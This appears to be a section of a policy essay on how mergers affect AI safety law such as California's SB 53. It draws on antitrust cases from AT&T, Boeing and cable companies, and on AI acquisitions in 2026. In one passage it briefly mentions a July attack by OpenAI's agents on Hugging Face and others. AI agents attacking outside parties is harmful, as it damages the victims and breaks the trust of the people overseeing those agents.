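A dominant firm can also produce a great deal for the public if the law requires it to share its inventions. For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the American telephone system, and its regulated revenue paid for Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor. In 1949 the federal government sued AT&T for shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market and sought to separate it from its manufacturing arm. Under a 1956 settlement, AT&T kept the manufacturer but had to license its roughly 7,800 existing patents free of charge to almost any American company and stay out of most other industries.

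*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares citations of Bell's patents with citations of similar patents from the same years to measure how much other companies built on Bell's inventions. In the first five years, follow-on inventions increased by about 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. None of the increase came from the telephone equipment industry, where AT&T still bought from its own manufacturer and competitors had few customers.

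The duty worked partly because it was simple. A company could tell whether it had received a licence, and nobody had to judge the quality of AT&T's research. The government could also credibly threaten to continue the lawsuit and try to break AT&T up. But the free licences covered research AT&T had already done, while the decree allowed reasonable royalties on later patents. A permanent duty to give away future inventions might have given AT&T less reason to invent.

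Sharing a method for detecting deceptive AI models would spread its benefits, but methods for training more capable models could spread danger if shared. Gan's model supports sharing capability findings in one special case, where every developer publishes them immediately, so none can get ahead and all slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan points out that real releases would not fully achieve this because they come late, leave out private work and reach foreign rivals.

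### Boeing and the punishment of a dominant supplier

In 1997 Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, its last American rival in large passenger jets. Airlines could still buy from Europe's Airbus, but the United States now depended on one domestic manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify aircraft as safe, relied on Boeing employees to do much of the checking for it. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of these employees reported "undue pressure".

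Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing employees had misled the FAA about when the system could activate. The FAA was delegating certification work to manufacturers before Boeing's 1997 merger, so the merger did not create this weakness. But it left the government with fewer alternatives to Boeing when it had to decide how to punish the company.

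In January 2021 Boeing agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement under which prosecutors would drop a fraud charge if the company complied for three years. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, about 21 hours of Boeing's 2018 revenue. Most of the rest was $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, which Boeing had already included in its accounts. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor.

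In January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors concluded that May that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the government made a new agreement with Boeing that required no guilty plea. The judge dismissed the case at the government's request, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public.

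Prosecutors may have settled for several reasons, including the risk of losing at trial, so the case doesn't prove that Boeing's importance protected it. But a conviction could have endangered Boeing's federal contracts, and the government had an interest in avoiding that.

The FAA had stronger tools than the prosecutors. It grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and by January 2020 Boeing expected the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion. After the 2024 accident, the FAA took the smaller step of barring Boeing from building more than 38 of the planes a month. Airlines could keep flying the ones they had, but Boeing could not exceed that rate until it satisfied the FAA. A similar sanction for AI, which SB 53 does not give California the power to impose, could bar a developer from releasing new models or taking on new customers until it filed a missing report, while existing customers kept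 their service.

### The AI mergers of 2026

SpaceX merged with the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and bought the coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion later that year. The deal took effect on August 14, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Cursor had relied heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic while competing with their coding tools, according to the Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026).

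The purchase removed an independent buyer of models, but the number of racers in Gan's model would stay the same because Cursor was not a leading frontier developer. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that more than 3,000 customers each paid Cursor at least $100,000 a year. A company of that size could have insisted on good safety reports before choosing a supplier. Cursor was also developing its own models and might have become a competitor.

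Developers also depend on each other, which a count of companies would not show. Bloomberg reports that SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google. A regulator that disrupted SpaceX's data centres could therefore disrupt Anthropic and Google too, and both may hesitate to criticize a rival whose chips they use.

In September The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. Hugging Face hosts other companies' models but is not a frontier developer, so this deal would not reduce the number of frontier developers either. But Hugging Face, a victim of the July attack by OpenAI's agents, was the first to disclose it. It was independent at the time and had little reason to protect OpenAI. Nvidia sells chips to the leading developers, so it would have more to lose by embarrassing one of them. Nvidia might disclose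 a future attack just as quickly, but the public would depend on a company with a conflict of interest.

### Who would owe what under SB 53

Suppose Alder, a large developer, buys Elm, which has trained one frontier model and has revenue of $50 million. Before the sale, Elm owes only the short transparency report and incident reports, and SB 53 sets no penalty if it fails to provide them. The duties that apply after the sale depend on the form of the deal.

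| Change | Who probably owes the duties | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps Elm as a subsidiary | Elm, now as a large developer, and Alder for its own models | No set time for Elm to prepare |
| Alder absorbs Elm | Alder | Elm's stricter promises may disappear |
| Alder buys Elm's model but not the company | Alder | Elm's past liabilities may stay with Elm |
| A firm that has never trained a frontier model buys Elm's model | Possibly nobody | The buyer may not count as a developer |
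| Alder moves its model work to a new subsidiary | The subsidiary, as a large developer | The subsidiary can write a weaker framework |

In the first case, the merger adds to Elm's legal duties. The California Legislature's act counts the revenue of companies that control a developer, so Alder's revenue makes Elm a large developer. Elm must then publish a framework and risk summaries, and it can face penalties. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that affiliates might include major investors. If a major investor already controlled Elm, Elm could have been a large developer before Alder bought it.

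It is unclear when Elm would become a large developer. The test uses what a developer "together with its affiliates" earned in the previous calendar year. If the sale closes in August 2027, Elm may become large that day because Alder earned enough in 2026. But Elm could argue that Alder was not its affiliate in 2026, which would postpone the change until January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's text is clearer about one duty, giving a newly large developer 90 days before it must hire an auditor.

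If Alder absorbs Elm, Alder's framework must cover Elm's model as well as its own. Under ordinary corporate law, Alder would normally also take on Elm's debts and liabilities. If Alder buys only the model, it usually doesn't take on those liabilities unless the contract transfers them or a court holds Alder responsible.

The fourth case reveals the most serious gap. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A cloud company that bought Elm's model and sold access to it unchanged would not clearly fit this definition. Fine-tuning the model might not change this, because the definition refers to the computing power that the person itself has used or intends to use. California could respond that the law requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

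Alder would still be covered under the revenue test if it moved work to a subsidiary, but the move could weaken its promises. Alder's framework bars the release of any model that scores above 50% on the biological weapons test. A new subsidiary could publish its own framework with a limit of 70%. SB 53 requires a developer to give reasons when it materially modifies its framework, but the subsidiary could say that this was its first framework and not a modification. In New York, a breach by the subsidiary might also count as a first violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million, even if Alder already faced fines of up to $3 million for any further violation of its own.

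Affiliates might also divide the training. If two subsidiaries each used 0.6 × 10^26 operations on the same model, the total would exceed the threshold, but neither would reach it alone. SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but not their computing power. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting together, which should close this gap, but SB 53 has no such definition.

SB 53 does not explain how two separate companies should divide the duty to publish a report on a model they develop together. SpaceX and Cursor launched their first joint model, Grok 4.5, in July, before the purchase closed. If the model exceeded the threshold, SpaceX was the obvious company to publish the report.

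### Making duties pass to the buyer

A legislature could close most of these gaps by making anyone who acquires or operates a frontier model responsible for the duties attached to it. The buyer should also have to keep the seller's framework until the buyer publishes a replacement and justifies every weaker term. This would make it harder to drop a promise through a change of owner. Some promises will no longer make sense after a merger, so the regulator could approve exceptions.

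New York and Illinois already require large developers to file a new disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes. The statement identifies the responsible company but does not keep the previous owner's promises in force. New York's enforcement clause also refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement. That wording might cover the cloud company in the example, although the law does not define that term "large frontier model".

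### Merger conditions and what happens when they expire

A government can demand commitments before it allows a merger. The company wants approval, so the government has more bargaining power than it will have afterwards. The main weakness of these commitments is that most expire.

The satellite radio companies Sirius and XM merged in 2008 after promising the FCC not to raise their basic price for three years. The promise expired in July 2011, and in January 2012 the merged company raised the price 12%, from $12.95 to $14.49 a month. Some of the increase may have reflected higher costs, but the merger had also removed the only rival satellite service.

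Companies keep other promises past their deadlines. When Comcast bought control of NBCUniversal in 2011, it agreed to offer cheap internet service to poor families for three years. It extended the offer indefinitely in 2014 while seeking approval for another merger, and kept it after that merger failed. Charter, another cable company, could not impose data caps for seven years after its 2016 purchase of Time Warner Cable. It asked the FCC to end the condition early, then withdrew the request, and did not introduce caps when the condition expired in 2023. Commitments seem to last when they attract customers or help a company win its next approval, and an expensive safety report might do neither.

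New York's experience with Charter also shows how hard it is to punish a company after a merger. The state had approved the purchase on condition that Charter extend its network to 145,000 homes and businesses in less populated areas. In 2018 regulators concluded that Charter was counting addresses that did not qualify, withdrew their approval and ordered the company to leave the state. But Charter had more than two million customers there, and removing it would have been extremely disruptive. The state let it stay under a 2019 settlement that gave it until 2021 to finish and required another $12 million for broadband. The numerical target still helped, because it gave the state something specific to demand.

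The FCC can set such conditions because it can consider the public interest when a merger transfers broadcasting or other licences. AI developers hold no comparable licence, so AI regulators lack that opportunity. Federal antitrust agencies can challenge AI mergers, but they would have to link their demands to competition. The risk of a challenge can still matter to a buyer. *Musk makes first purchase after becoming trillionaire* (Geo News, 2026) reports that SpaceX agreed to pay $4 billion if antitrust problems stopped the Cursor deal. A legislature that wanted safety conditions would need to empower an authority to review transfers of frontier models, and should let it renew the conditions while the danger remains.

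### Penalties after a merger

Maximum fines based on revenue rise automatically when developers merge, unlike SB 53's fixed maximum. If two developers with $40 billion each in revenue merged, a maximum fine of 3% of revenue would rise from $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion. The law would need to count the whole group's revenue, or the company could lower its maximum fine by putting its models in a subsidiary that earned very little.

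The higher maximum helps only if the authority remains willing to use it. If the merger cut the chance that officials would punish a breach from 5% to 2.5%, the expected penalty would still be $60 million. Officials would have less reason to hesitate over a sanction that doesn't interrupt existing services, such as the FAA's production limit.
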